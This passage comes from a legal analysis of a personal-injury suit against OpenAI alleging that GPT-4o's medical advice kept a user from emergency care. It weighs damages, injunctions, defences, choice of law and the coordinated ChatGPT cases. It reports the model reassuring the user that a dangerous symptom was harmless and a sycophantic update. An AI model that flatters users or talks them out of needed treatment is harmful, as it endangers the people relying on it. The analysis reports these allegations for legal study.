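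Winters' hospital bills and lost wages may be a better basis for his right to sue than either. According to The UCL Practitioner's *Kwikset expressly disapproves Buckland and Citizens of Humanity on restitution issue* (2011), the *Kwikset* court refused to limit the right to sue to people whose losses qualify for restitution. Winters could therefore cite money he lost but OpenAI never received. A judge might still doubt that voters meant the UCL to cover the costs of a personal injury.

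Restitution would be small whatever loss he relies on. Private plaintiffs cannot use the UCL to take a company's profits beyond what it owes them. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2011) traces this rule to a decision from 2000 about a landlord. California has since let public prosecutors seek those profits, according to the law firm Steptoe. Winters could recover his subscription fees without also seeking an injunction, because the California Supreme Court has held that a plaintiff can seek restitution alone.

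### Compensation for the injury

The other seven claims could bring Winters far more money. He seeks compensation for economic losses, such as medical costs and lost earnings, and for pain and suffering. The complaint gives no figure because California law forbids plaintiffs from stating one in a personal-injury complaint. OpenAI can demand a separate statement of the amount.

No fixed limit applies to any award for pain and suffering. If Winters were suing a licensed doctor for malpractice, California would cap it at $470,000 in 2026. The cap protects only licensed health care providers, so OpenAI can't use it, even if a court decides that ChatGPT practised medicine.

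Winters also wants the defendants held jointly and severally liable, but California restricts that for pain and suffering. Under Proposition 51, which voters passed in 1986, each defendant normally pays only its own share of such damages. If a jury assigned 20% of the fault to someone else, such as the ambulance crew that called Winters stable, OpenAI would not have to cover that share of the pain-and-suffering damages. It could still have to pay all the economic damages, less any reduction for Winters' own fault.

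The complaint also requests interest and legal fees. Winters' lawyers seek the fees under section 1021.5 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which allows fee awards in lawsuits that bring a significant benefit to the public. An injunction would help them qualify, because a payment to Winters for his injuries would mainly benefit him. A judge could still deny the fees if Winters stood to win enough money to justify the cost of suing.

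### Punitive damages

Punitive damages are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. Under section 3294 of California's Civil Code, Winters must prove oppression, fraud or malice by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than he faces on his other claims. Malice includes "despicable conduct" that shows a wilful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. The defendant must have known its conduct would probably be dangerous and deliberately gone ahead, so carelessness isn't enough.

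Tech Justice Law alleges oppression and malice in one sentence for each of the ordinary negligence claims (paragraphs 150 and 165). The other damages claims also ask for punitive damages but don't mention section 3294. California judges expect specific facts to support such a request, so OpenAI may ask the court to strike it.

A company doesn't owe punitive damages merely because an employee behaved badly. An officer, director or managing agent must have:

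- committed the misconduct,
- authorised it or approved it afterwards, or
- known that the employee was unfit and kept him on in conscious disregard of other people's safety.

In *White v. Ultramar* (1999), the California Supreme Court defined managing agents as people with substantial authority over corporate policy. An engineer who shortened a test would not qualify, and the head of a safety team might not either. Altman qualifies because he is an officer. If he cut the safety tests knowing that users would probably be hurt, his conduct would count against OpenAI.

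The evidence so far is much weaker than in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), California's best-known case on punitive damages for a defective design. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank was dangerous, and its managers knew of inexpensive fixes but sold the car without them. An appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages. Winters would need similar proof that a senior person at OpenAI knew GPT-4o was talking sick people out of treatment. The sycophantic update of April 2025 probably doesn't supply that proof, because OpenAI's quick withdrawal of it suggests concern for users rather than disregard.

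The size of any punitive award would depend partly on Winters' actual losses. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional.

### The rules for an injunction

California Business and Professions Code § 17203, as quoted by Counsel Stack, lets a judge make whatever orders "may be necessary" to prevent unfair competition. The California Supreme Court held in *McGill v. Citibank* (2017) that a plaintiff who has lost money can seek an order protecting the general public without bringing a class action. So Winters doesn't have to be at risk of using ChatGPT for medical advice again to seek such an order.

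OpenAI can cite two state appeals court decisions against Winters. In *Madrid v. Perot Systems* (2005), the court refused to allow an injunction over past conduct that was unlikely to recur, and OpenAI could argue that its conduct involving GPT-4o is also in the past. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), another court declined to enforce staffing rules for nursing homes, partly because a health agency was better equipped to do so. OpenAI could similarly argue that regulators should supervise medical AI.

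### Ending chats and refusing medical questions

Winters wants ChatGPT to end a conversation automatically when someone needs immediate medical help. This request still matters because it isn't limited to GPT-4o. A court could order some kind of emergency safeguard, but Winters would first have to prove that OpenAI's current models pose a similar danger.

OpenAI disputes that. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reports that Ashley Alexander, OpenAI's vice president of health products, said its latest GPT-5 models correctly recommended emergency care more than 99% of the time and avoided unnecessary emergency referrals 99% of the time. These figures come from OpenAI's own evaluations, which may be easier for the models than conversations with frightened people who leave out symptoms.

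Even at that accuracy, an automatic cut-off would do some harm. If one health conversation in 1,000 involved an emergency, a system that was right 99% of the time would correctly end 990 conversations in a million and wrongly end 9,990, or about ten for every emergency it caught. An order to display emergency instructions without ending the chat would avoid these mistaken cut-offs.

The request for "hard-coded refusals" of questions about diagnosis and treatment is much broader. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health-related questions. Many of them want to understand a test result or prepare for an appointment, and if ChatGPT refused, they would have to use a search engine or go without an answer.

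Winters' lawyers also want refusals "that cannot be circumvented". No developer can promise that, because users can rephrase a question or present it as fiction. A judge is unlikely to issue an order that OpenAI would inevitably violate. A rule against telling users they don't need a doctor would be narrower and closer to what Winters says harmed him, though OpenAI could object to that on free-speech grounds too.

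### Destroying or withdrawing GPT-4o

OpenAI has already withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It first removed the model in August 2025 but restored it for paying subscribers after users protested. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) dates the final removal to February 13, 2026. By then, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, although some had become attached to it.

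OpenAI had removed GPT-4o only from ChatGPT when The Next Web wrote in July that the company had "retired" the model. Outside developers can still use two versions from 2024 in their own software. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut those down on January 14, 2027, but said that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated access to retired models. An order against offering GPT-4o to anyone would therefore have some effect, because it could close that exception and prevent OpenAI from bringing the model back, as the company did in 2025.

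A court could order a withdrawal fairly easily if Winters proved his case, and few ChatGPT users would notice. Some developers would have to switch models sooner or give up dedicated access. The order would not directly bind Microsoft, which Winters didn't sue. Microsoft sets its own retirement dates for the OpenAI models it hosts, according to an answer on Microsoft Learn (2026).

Preventing the use of GPT-4o does not require destroying it, and destroying it would eliminate evidence that Winters and the other people suing over the model need. The versions still available to developers date from August and November 2024, so they cannot replace the one Winters used in June 2025. A judge willing to order destruction would probably delay it until all those cases, including any appeals, were over.

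### Deleting the training data

Winters also wants OpenAI to delete "all training data and derivatives built from consumer usage of GPT-4o". The best precedents come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the U.S. consumer-protection agency, which has made several companies delete models as well as data:

- **Cambridge Analytica (2019).** The FTC ordered the firm to delete Facebook data that it had collected deceptively, along with any algorithms derived from the data.
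- **Everalbum (2021).** This photo app had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. It agreed to delete the models it had developed with users' photos.
- **WW International (2022).** The company, formerly Weight Watchers, had collected children's data through a diet app without proper parental consent. It agreed to destroy the algorithms it had built with that data.

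These orders show that deleting a model is a recognised remedy. California judges also pay attention to FTC law, because the UCL resembles the federal statute that the agency enforces. However, Everalbum and WW International agreed to their orders in settlements, and Cambridge Analytica, which was bankrupt, didn't contest its case, so these cases don't establish whether a court would impose deletion on a company that fought it.

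More importantly, the FTC's targets had obtained or kept the data improperly, whereas Winters complains about ChatGPT's advice to him, not about how OpenAI collected his messages. To use these precedents, he would need to show that OpenAI deceived him about how it would use his chats or trained on them without permission.

The word "derivatives" could also greatly broaden the order. If OpenAI used conversations with GPT-4o to train later models, the order, read literally, would require OpenAI to delete those models too, and ChatGPT users could lose access to the current versions. A court would be more likely to order OpenAI to delete Winters' own conversations once the litigation ends, which would not affect other users.

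### Warnings and data records

Warnings are the easiest part of the requested relief for a court to order. Winters wants OpenAI to disclose that GPT-4o may create psychological dependency and give dangerous medical advice. As drafted, this would achieve very little, because consumers can no longer choose GPT-4o in ChatGPT. If the request covered the current models, it could affect millions of people. The warnings would be only a minor inconvenience to users, though users might learn to ignore a warning that appeared with every answer.

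Winters also wants OpenAI to tell consumers about all the data sources used to train generative AI models, and to keep "auditable data-provenance controls", meaning records that let an outsider trace where the data came from. A California law in force since January 2026 already requires developers to publish a general summary of their training data, so an order requiring only such a summary would add little.

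Both requests still apply to current models and would place almost no direct burden on users. But Winters doesn't allege that bad training data caused GPT-4o's advice, or that he would have acted differently if he had known its sources. A judge could easily find these orders unnecessary to prevent the practices he complains about.

### Pausing ChatGPT Health

The pause would affect a product that has changed since Winters' lawyers drafted the complaint. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026, and first offered it to a limited group as a separate space within ChatGPT. On July 23, the day after Winters reportedly sued, OpenAI opened the feature to all adult US users on the web and Apple's mobile devices. In November, it announced plans for Mac and Android versions, though Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026) found no release date.

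Users can now connect their medical records and let ChatGPT use them in any conversation. OpenAI made that change after finding that people with early access had held more than 70% of their health conversations outside the separate space. Pausing the feature would disconnect the records, but ordinary ChatGPT could still answer medical questions. A pause would not have helped Winters, who used ordinary ChatGPT and uploaded his own test results.

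Users would lose some convenience and perhaps some safety, since a model with access to a person's medication records may flag a danger that the person forgot to mention. But connected records could also make a wrong answer more convincing. The *Nature Medicine* study of ChatGPT Health supports caution, but OpenAI has since moved to newer models, so Winters would need tests of those.

Winters' lawyers ask the court to pause all "healthcare-related products" that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. Read broadly, that phrase could include ChatGPT itself. The pause would not cover ChatGPT for Healthcare, the separate service for medical organisations, which OpenAI describes in *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*.

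The pause would last until independent auditors found the product safe, but the complaint doesn't specify who would choose them or how safe the product would have to be. A court could appoint an expert and set a standard, such as a maximum rate of missed emergencies, or it might follow *Alvarado* and leave that work to a regulator. Winters doesn't allege that he used ChatGPT Health or lost money because of it, so he may not have the right to challenge it under the UCL.

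Winters seeks the pause of ChatGPT Health as part of a final judgment, so it would not come soon. To get one before trial, he would have to request a preliminary injunction and show that he was likely to win and that waiting would do more harm than a temporary halt.

### Errors that an amendment could fix

Several drafting errors affect what Winters could recover. The most serious is that his lawyers relied on laws governing the claims of dead people. An heir who sues on a dead person's behalf can recover only what that person lost before death. Under that rule, Winters would have no basis for recovering the cost of his future medical care or his lost future earnings.

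| Error in the complaint | Possible consequence | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| The first five claims and the seventh cite statutes about dead people's claims. | OpenAI can ask the court to strike the citations or the damages that depend on them. | Remove the citations and seek damages for a living person. |
| The closing list of relief asks for "survival damages" on behalf of "successors-in-interest". | Winters' future losses are missing from the list. | Ask for his past and future losses. |
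| The list requests damages only for claims one to four. | It contradicts the text of claims five, seven and eight, which also seek damages. | Add those three claims. |
| The list places the UCL injunction under the "fifth" claim. | The actual fifth claim is for negligence based on the licensing laws. | Move it to the sixth. |
| Paragraph 199 seeks restitution, but the list doesn't. | OpenAI could argue that Winters has dropped the request. | Add restitution. |
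| Paragraph 199 asks ChatGPT to end chats about self-harm, while the list refers to medical emergencies. | The judge can't tell which order Winters wants. | Use the medical version in both places. |
| The list refers to "ChatGPT-4o Health". | OpenAI has no product with that name. | Describe the current Health feature. |

None of these mistakes should decide the case. Early in a case, California lets a plaintiff amend the complaint once without permission, and judges usually allow later corrections. If OpenAI contests the suit, the court can also grant relief that the closing list omits, as long as the facts alleged in the complaint support it.

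Winters could use the same amendment to explain why he bought ChatGPT Plus and to direct his requests at OpenAI's current models. Rewording alone can't establish that ChatGPT Health caused him a loss, so someone who has used and paid for that product would be a better plaintiff to seek the pause.

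## OpenAI's response and the defences open to it

OpenAI has responded to Winters in the press. Published coverage of the case, including the client note from ArentFox Schiff, mentions no answer, demurrer or other motion by the company, though the court's register could contain one. A California defendant normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, but coordination with other cases usually pauses that deadline until the judge sets a common schedule.

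### What OpenAI has said about Winters

CBS News' *OpenAI faces lawsuit alleging ChatGPT provided inaccurate medical advice* (2026) reports the company's main response, in which spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it in place of medical care, diagnosis or treatment. He added that people commonly look up health information online, and that AI can help them find clearer answers, organise their questions and prepare to talk to medical professionals. He called it misguided to blame chatbots alone when a person's care goes wrong, and warned that doing so could keep people from useful tools.

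The Next Web reported that OpenAI made a similar point to Futurism, objecting to treating chatbots as "the whole story behind people's medical decisions". Quartz (2026) reported that Pusateri also cited the company's terms of service and said newer models are better at recognising when a user needs professional care.

In these statements, OpenAI doesn't dispute any of the messages Winters quotes. Its argument is about responsibility, and Winters could use parts of it against the company. Saying that ChatGPT is not a doctor doesn't answer the unlicensed-practice claim, since only someone without a licence can break that law. Winters' lawyers will probably also quote the remark about newer models as a concession that GPT-4o was worse at spotting emergencies, although improving a product doesn't prove that the old version was defective.

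The comparison with internet searches helps OpenAI more. Winters had researched his symptoms online for years, so a jury might see his use of ChatGPT as a continuation of that habit. But a search engine mostly sends people to pages that others wrote, whereas ChatGPT wrote him a diagnosis.

### What OpenAI has argued in other cases

OpenAI gave a fuller account of its defences in November 2025, when it answered a suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide. MLex's *OpenAI*, a page that tracks the case, lists strict liability, negligence and unfair competition among the parents' claims, and Winters makes the same three claims.

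OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said the chatbot had directed the boy to seek help more than 100 times, and it blamed the death on his failure to heed those warnings and other people's failure to respond to his distress. It also accused him of misusing ChatGPT, because its terms barred minors from using it without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm. The Verge reported that OpenAI also invoked Section 230, a federal law that protects online services.

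OpenAI could easily adapt the causation argument to Winters, whose church and family urged him to go to the hospital. But it would need to count the referrals again, because the complaint describes only a handful.

Misuse is a weaker defence here because Winters was an adult and OpenAI's policies did not forbid people to ask about their own symptoms. Under California's standard jury instruction, a defendant must prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI could hardly prove that about medical questions. In August 2024 it wrote that models like GPT-4o could "widen access to health-related information", which Tech Justice Law quotes in paragraph 77 of the complaint.

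In September 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a woman's suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument helps OpenAI much less against Winters, because courts hesitate to hold a company liable for a stranger's crime, but Winters was the user and told ChatGPT about the symptoms that put him in danger.

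OpenAI has already won one case partly because of its disclaimers. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued for defamation in Georgia after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit had accused Walters of embezzlement. In May 2025 a state judge ruled for OpenAI before trial. She found, among other things, that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, because OpenAI had warned users about errors. The journalist didn't believe the output and checked it. Winters says he did believe ChatGPT, and he is suing over a physical injury, so the ruling helps OpenAI mainly as an example of a judge giving weight to its disclaimers.

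OpenAI has argued less in its public comments on two other suits. When Samuel Nelson's family sued over his overdose, Pusateri said the conversations involved an older version of ChatGPT that was no longer available, according to Analytics Insight's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Guided Teen's Drug Use*. OpenAI could say the same about Winters' chats, which would help it resist an injunction, but withdrawing a product doesn't cancel liability for injuries it has already caused.

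In the other suit, the insurer Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence in Illinois, a theory close to Winters' fifth claim. The Law Reporters' *OpenAI faces US lawsuit alleging ChatGPT practised law without licence* quotes OpenAI's reply that the complaint "lacks any merit whatsoever", but that reply doesn't show how the company would defend itself.

### Section 230 and the source of ChatGPT's words

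Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This is why people usually can't sue a social network over what another user posted. If Section 230 covered ChatGPT's answers, it could end most of Winters' claims.

The defence depends on who provided the information. Under the statute, a provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. OpenAI could argue that GPT-4o learned from text written by millions of other people, and that Winters' own prompts determined what it produced. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court read the immunity broadly, applying it to a woman who had reposted another person's article online.

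But that article existed before she posted it, whereas GPT-4o generated the message telling Winters that his groin tenderness was "not something dangerous." In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court denied immunity to a housing website for questions it had written and required users to answer, because the site had helped develop the unlawful content. OpenAI contributed far more to ChatGPT's answers than that website did to its users' profiles. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 Supreme Court argument that Section 230 would not protect AI-generated content. The two members of Congress who wrote the law have taken the same view, but these opinions do not bind courts.

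Winters has a second way to avoid the immunity. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, which they said had encouraged their sons to drive recklessly. The same appeals court let the case proceed because the parents were challenging the app's design and their claim didn't depend on holding Snap responsible for anyone's post. Winters could present his complaints about the memory settings and the missing emergency cut-off as challenges to the product's design.

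Section 230 therefore looks like a weak defence to this suit. It would be stronger if ChatGPT had simply reproduced a passage from someone else's website.

### The First Amendment and liability for advice

OpenAI could argue instead that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech and that damages would punish it for them. This is hard to reconcile with a Section 230 defence, because it treats the words as OpenAI's own expression, while Section 230 would require OpenAI to attribute them to other people. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court reasoned that if TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression, Section 230 did not protect them. However, California lets defendants plead inconsistent defences, and OpenAI could avoid some of the conflict by relying on its users' right to receive information.

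In the Garcia case, Judge Anne Conway left open whether a chatbot's output is speech. Even if a California judge treated ChatGPT's output as speech, Winters could cite *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A Los Angeles radio station had offered prizes to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around the area. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station and rejected its free-speech defence, reasoning that the First Amendment doesn't excuse a physical injury merely because it was caused by words.

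OpenAI would cite *Olivia N. v. National Broadcasting Co.* (1981), in which a girl's attackers had allegedly copied an assault in a television film. A state appeals court held that she could not recover damages from the network unless the film had incited the crime. Incitement in the legal sense means urging immediate lawless action, which ChatGPT didn't do, so Winters would lose if a court applied that standard to him.

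Winters can distinguish the film because it addressed the general public, while ChatGPT advised one man about his own body. Justice Byron White made a similar distinction in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), a case about an investment newsletter, reasoning that the state has more power over someone who personally handles a client's affairs than over someone who publishes general advice. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court described malpractice suits as a traditional way of regulating professional conduct.

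*Chiles v. Salazar* has made that tradition less secure, but Winters is suing to be compensated for careless advice, not to suppress a viewpoint. A judge would probably let the negligence claims proceed despite this defence. The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle to the order Winters wants, which would make ChatGPT refuse questions about diagnosis and treatment, because it would block answers for everyone and most of those answers are lawful.

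OpenAI could raise the issue early through an anti-SLAPP motion, a California procedure for quickly ending weak suits that target speech on public issues. PDX, the pharmacy software company in the *Hardin* case, filed such a motion and lost. OpenAI would also have to overcome *FilmOn v. DoubleVerify* (2019), in which the California Supreme Court denied this protection to confidential reports a company wrote for paying clients. Private messages to a subscriber about his dizziness look much like those reports.

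### The terms of use

Under the OpenAI terms in force when Winters signed up in June 2024, users accepted that they relied on ChatGPT's output at their "sole risk". They also agreed to limit OpenAI's liability to $100 or what they had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was more, and to take disputes to private arbitration unless they opted out within 30 days of creating an account.

The limits on liability in OpenAI's terms probably won't protect it from most of this suit. Section 1668 of California's Civil Code invalidates contracts that excuse a party from its own fraud, wilful injury or violation of law. If OpenAI broke the medical licensing law, it could not use its terms to escape responsibility for doing so. A state appeals court also held in *Westlye v. Look Sports* (1993), a case about rented ski bindings, that a signed release did not defeat a strict product-liability claim.

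The outcome for ordinary negligence is less certain, because California courts often enforce the releases that gyms and ski resorts use, but make an exception for services that the public needs. In the leading case, *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a release of negligence claims that a hospital had required a patient to sign before admitting him. Winters can argue that ChatGPT is more like the hospital than a gym, and OpenAI can argue the opposite. Winters' argument becomes stronger as more people depend on ChatGPT for medical advice, so OpenAI's own publicity about health use would help him.

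**Arbitration** is the more serious threat. It would move the injury claims from a jury to a largely private process, with less access to documents and little chance of a precedent that other users could cite. The arbitration clause covers claims "arising out of or relating to" the service, which is broad enough to include personal injury. Unlike Adam Raine's parents, Winters is an adult who held the account himself. The complaint doesn't mention the clause or whether he opted out.

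Winters would first argue that he never properly agreed to arbitration. In *Sellers v. JustAnswer* (2021), customers of a website that sells answers from doctors, lawyers and other experts had supposedly accepted its terms by paying for a question. A state appeals court refused to send their case to arbitration because the site's notice about the terms was not conspicuous enough. The outcome for Winters would depend on what the sign-up screen looked like in June 2024, and whether he accepted the terms again when he subscribed a year later.

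If OpenAI takes a substantial part in the court case before asking for arbitration, Winters could also argue that it waited too long. In *Quach v. Commerce Club* (2024), a casino litigated for 13 months before asking for arbitration. The California Supreme Court held that a party can lose the right to arbitrate through its own conduct, even if the delay didn't harm the other side. OpenAI may prefer court anyway, since forcing thousands of injured users into separate arbitrations could be expensive, and forcing a man who nearly died into arbitration would look bad.

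Even a valid arbitration clause could not eliminate Winters' request for orders that protect the public. *McGill v. Citibank* held that a company can't use such a clause to take away a consumer's right to seek these orders entirely.

### The bar on blaming an AI's autonomy

California removed another possible defence with Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore could not argue that it bears no responsibility because GPT-4o diagnosed dysautonomia autonomously.

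The law does not bar other defences, so a defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, and blame other people. When Pusateri objects to blaming chatbots alone, he is suggesting that Winters' decisions, and perhaps his doctors', also contributed, an argument the law allows.

Winters sued after the law took effect, but he was injured before then, and his complaint doesn't cite the statute. Courts presume that new laws don't apply to earlier conduct, which is also a problem for his fifth claim. That presumption usually doesn't cover rules about how to conduct a trial, but it does cover a rule that would attach new consequences to past conduct, as the California Supreme Court explained in *Elsner v. Uveges* (2004). OpenAI could argue that losing a defence is a new consequence. The dispute may never matter, because a company that designed, trained and operated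 a system would have had trouble with the autonomy defence under the older law too.

### Shared fault in three states

A jury could decide that both OpenAI and Winters were at fault. OpenAI would emphasise that he disregarded his church and family, relied on software labelled as fallible, and stayed home after he could no longer stand. Winters would reply that a sick man who follows confident medical advice is not careless, and that GPT-4o's design encouraged him to trust it.

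The effect of his share of the fault depends heavily on which state's law applies. California reduces a plaintiff's damages in proportion to his fault, however large it is. The state's Supreme Court adopted this rule for negligence in *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975) and extended it to strict liability in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978).

Florida used a similar rule until March 2023, when it barred anyone more than 50% responsible for his own harm from recovering damages. Its statute applies the bar to strict liability as well as negligence. North Carolina still follows contributory negligence, under which a plaintiff whose carelessness contributed at all to his injury normally recovers nothing.

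Suppose a jury sets Winters' damages at $1 million and divides the fault only between him and OpenAI. In California, he receives $1 million reduced by his percentage of the fault. The same is true in Florida if his share of the fault is below the state's threshold.

| Governing law | Winters 40% at fault | Winters 60% at fault |
|---|---|---|
| California | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| Florida | $600,000 | $0 |
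| North Carolina | $0 | $0 |

In Florida, Winters would receive $500,000 if he were found 50% at fault, but nothing at 51%, which is over the state's threshold. In California, the same one-point increase would reduce his award by $10,000.

Both of the stricter states have exceptions. Florida's bar does not apply to medical negligence suits under its malpractice statute, but that statute is written for health care providers, so Winters would have trouble using it against a software company. In North Carolina, contributory negligence is not a defence to wilful or wanton conduct. To use that exception, Winters would need evidence similar to what he needs for punitive damages.

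### Where Winters lived when he fell ill

The complaint doesn't state where Winters lived in June and July 2025. Tech Justice Law gives only his current residence, Florida, and doesn't identify the church where he collapsed in June. If it was his last church, in North Carolina, he was probably living in or near that state and moved to Florida later, which would fit with the loss of his home.

News reports point to different states for Winters' injury. Blair (2026), in *Former pastor claims he almost died from ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice*, calls him a former Florida pastor whose most recent congregation was in North Carolina. Gentry, in *A Pastor Asked ChatGPT For Medical Advice. It Didn't End Well*, writes that he led a Florida church before his health crisis. The complaint deserves more weight because his own lawyers wrote it, even though it mistakenly refers to an injury in California.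 North Carolina is more likely, and his hospital records or the 911 call could establish where the injury happened.

### How a California court would choose the law

A California court starts with its own law and applies another state's only if a party asks for it. OpenAI would therefore have to raise the issue. The judge would then take three steps, which the California Supreme Court set out again in *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006):

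1. Determine whether the states' laws differ on the particular issue.
2. If they do, ask whether each state has a real interest in applying its own law to these facts.
3. If more than one does, apply the law of the state whose interest would suffer more if the court ignored it.

The first step is easy because the three states clearly differ on shared fault. North Carolina also differs on strict liability, which its legislature has abolished in product cases, so Winters' first two claims would fail under its law whether or not the court considered ChatGPT a product. Under Florida law they could survive, as Conway's ruling in the Garcia case suggests. Because California courts choose the law issue by issue, a judge could apply another state's rule on fault and still use California law for the unfair-competition claim.

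Winters' best authority on the second step is *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974). A Mexican man died in a California car accident, and the California defendants sought to apply Mexico's low limit on damages. The California Supreme Court refused, reasoning that Mexico had no interest in denying compensation to its own residents to protect Californians. North Carolina similarly gains little from protecting a San Francisco company against a man who lived in North Carolina, while California has an interest in deterring careless conduct by companies within its borders.

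OpenAI would cite *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010). A man exposed to asbestos in Oklahoma fell ill decades later in California and sued the New York company that had made the boiler he was exposed to. The California Supreme Court applied an Oklahoma law that barred his claim, even though the company was based elsewhere. It reasoned that a state may limit liability to attract outside businesses, and that a state normally has the strongest interest in conduct within its borders. OpenAI could describe North Carolina as the place where Winters received the advice and suffered the injury.

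The two cases leave room for argument, but the facts somewhat favour California law. The accident in *Hurtado* happened in California, which weakens the comparison. But in *McCann*, California's only real connection was that the plaintiff had moved there. Winters is challenging OpenAI's decisions in designing, training and operating GPT-4o, all of which it did in California.

OpenAI's terms may strengthen his position further, because they specify California law. In *Nedlloyd Lines v. Superior Court* (1992), the California Supreme Court held that a similar clause in a contract between businesses covered related injury claims as well as contract disputes. A judge might not extend that reading to a consumer's claim over blood clots. But if OpenAI uses the terms to demand arbitration or limit its liability, it will have difficulty arguing that the California law clause doesn't apply to the same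 dispute.

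## How the case relates to other 2026 lawsuits over ChatGPT

Several of OpenAI's possible defences, such as the argument that ChatGPT isn't a product, would also apply to dozens of other suits. Judge Ethan Schulman of the San Francisco Superior Court is handling 33 suits against the company together. His rulings could settle some of the main legal questions in Winters' case before anyone examines the hospital records.

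### The coordinated proceeding

A judge can bring similar suits filed in different California counties before one court, a procedure called coordination. Two of the organisations that represent Winters, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law, requested this in November 2025 for eight suits against OpenAI. Five concerned users who had died. Two of those users were aged 16 and 17, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog.

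Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on February 3, 2026, in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). He added four newer suits, bringing the total to twelve, and officially named the group ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, No. 5431. The suits came from San Francisco, Los Angeles, Alameda and San Diego counties.

OpenAI and Altman supported coordination. Adam Raine's parents and First County Bank, which is suing on behalf of Suzanne Adams' estate, opposed it. Murphy didn't record the opponents' reasons, but the Raines had sued first and risked having to wait for newer cases to catch up. OpenAI had more to gain, because without coordination it would have had to argue the same points in four counties.

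Murphy paused all twelve suits until a permanent judge took over, and Schulman is now that judge. In August he approved the plaintiffs' proposed leadership of four co-lead lawyers, one liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee. He said he would restructure the team if its members failed to cooperate, MLex reported.

The group had grown to 33 suits by December 1, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI has argued in court filings that ChatGPT is a service, which would mean product-liability law does not apply to it. As of early December, Schulman does not appear to have ruled on that argument or any demurrer, or set a trial date. A first trial could be years away. California's coordinated social media cases, which Judge Carolyn Kuhl oversees in Los Angeles, took about three years to reach one.

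### What coordination combines

Under coordination, one judge manages the evidence, the motions and usually the trials. The equivalent federal procedure covers only the stages before trial. Each plaintiff keeps a separate complaint and must prove their own injury, whereas a class action can bind thousands of people through a single judgment.

The main benefit for Winters would be shared evidence. All the plaintiffs who used GPT-4o want OpenAI's records of the 2024 launch, the memory feature and the sycophantic update, and their lawyers can obtain them once for all their cases. Winters would still need to request material that most of the others don't need, such as any tests of how often GPT-4o missed a medical emergency.

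Coordination also has a disadvantage for Winters. The lead lawyers will argue the common questions for everyone and will choose arguments that suit the majority. Many of the other suits concern suicide or delusions, so the lawyers may emphasise emotional dependence when they argue that ChatGPT is a defective product. That argument could succeed without establishing that wrong medical advice is a product defect.

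Plaintiffs in large coordinated groups often file one master complaint and add short individual forms. If Schulman ordered that here, Winters could drop the passages that don't fit him, such as the one about delusions. He would probably have to plead the medical licensing claim separately.

A ruling for OpenAI on the product question could end Winters' first and second claims and similar claims by the other plaintiffs. It would not decide whether the recliner caused his clots or whether he would have listened to a warning. The licensing claim would need a separate ruling. Four of the original eight suits included negligence per se claims, as The Volokh Conspiracy notes, but those plaintiffs relied on California's ban on deliberately aiding, advising or encouraging suicide. One also cited the manslaughter statute.

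Winters has one advantage over those four plaintiffs, who must show that OpenAI acted deliberately. That is difficult when software wrote the messages. The medical licensing law does not require intent to cause harm. But both theories require a judge to apply a criminal law to a chatbot's words, so if judges refuse to do that in the suicide cases, Winters' fifth claim is more likely to fail.

### Whether Winters' case has joined the group

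ArentFox Schiff says that the court has added Winters' case to the coordinated proceeding. That is probably right, but other accounts support it only indirectly. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law had filed a dozen suits against OpenAI in California courts before October and that "many" of them had joined the coordinated proceeding, but it doesn't name Winters' case among them.

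Someone must ask the coordination judge to add a new suit to the coordinated cases, and the other side can object. In February, Murphy left out a thirteenth suit, *Knowlton v. OpenAI*, because he had no evidence that anyone had given proper notice of it. The court's register would show whether Schulman has signed an order adding Winters' case.

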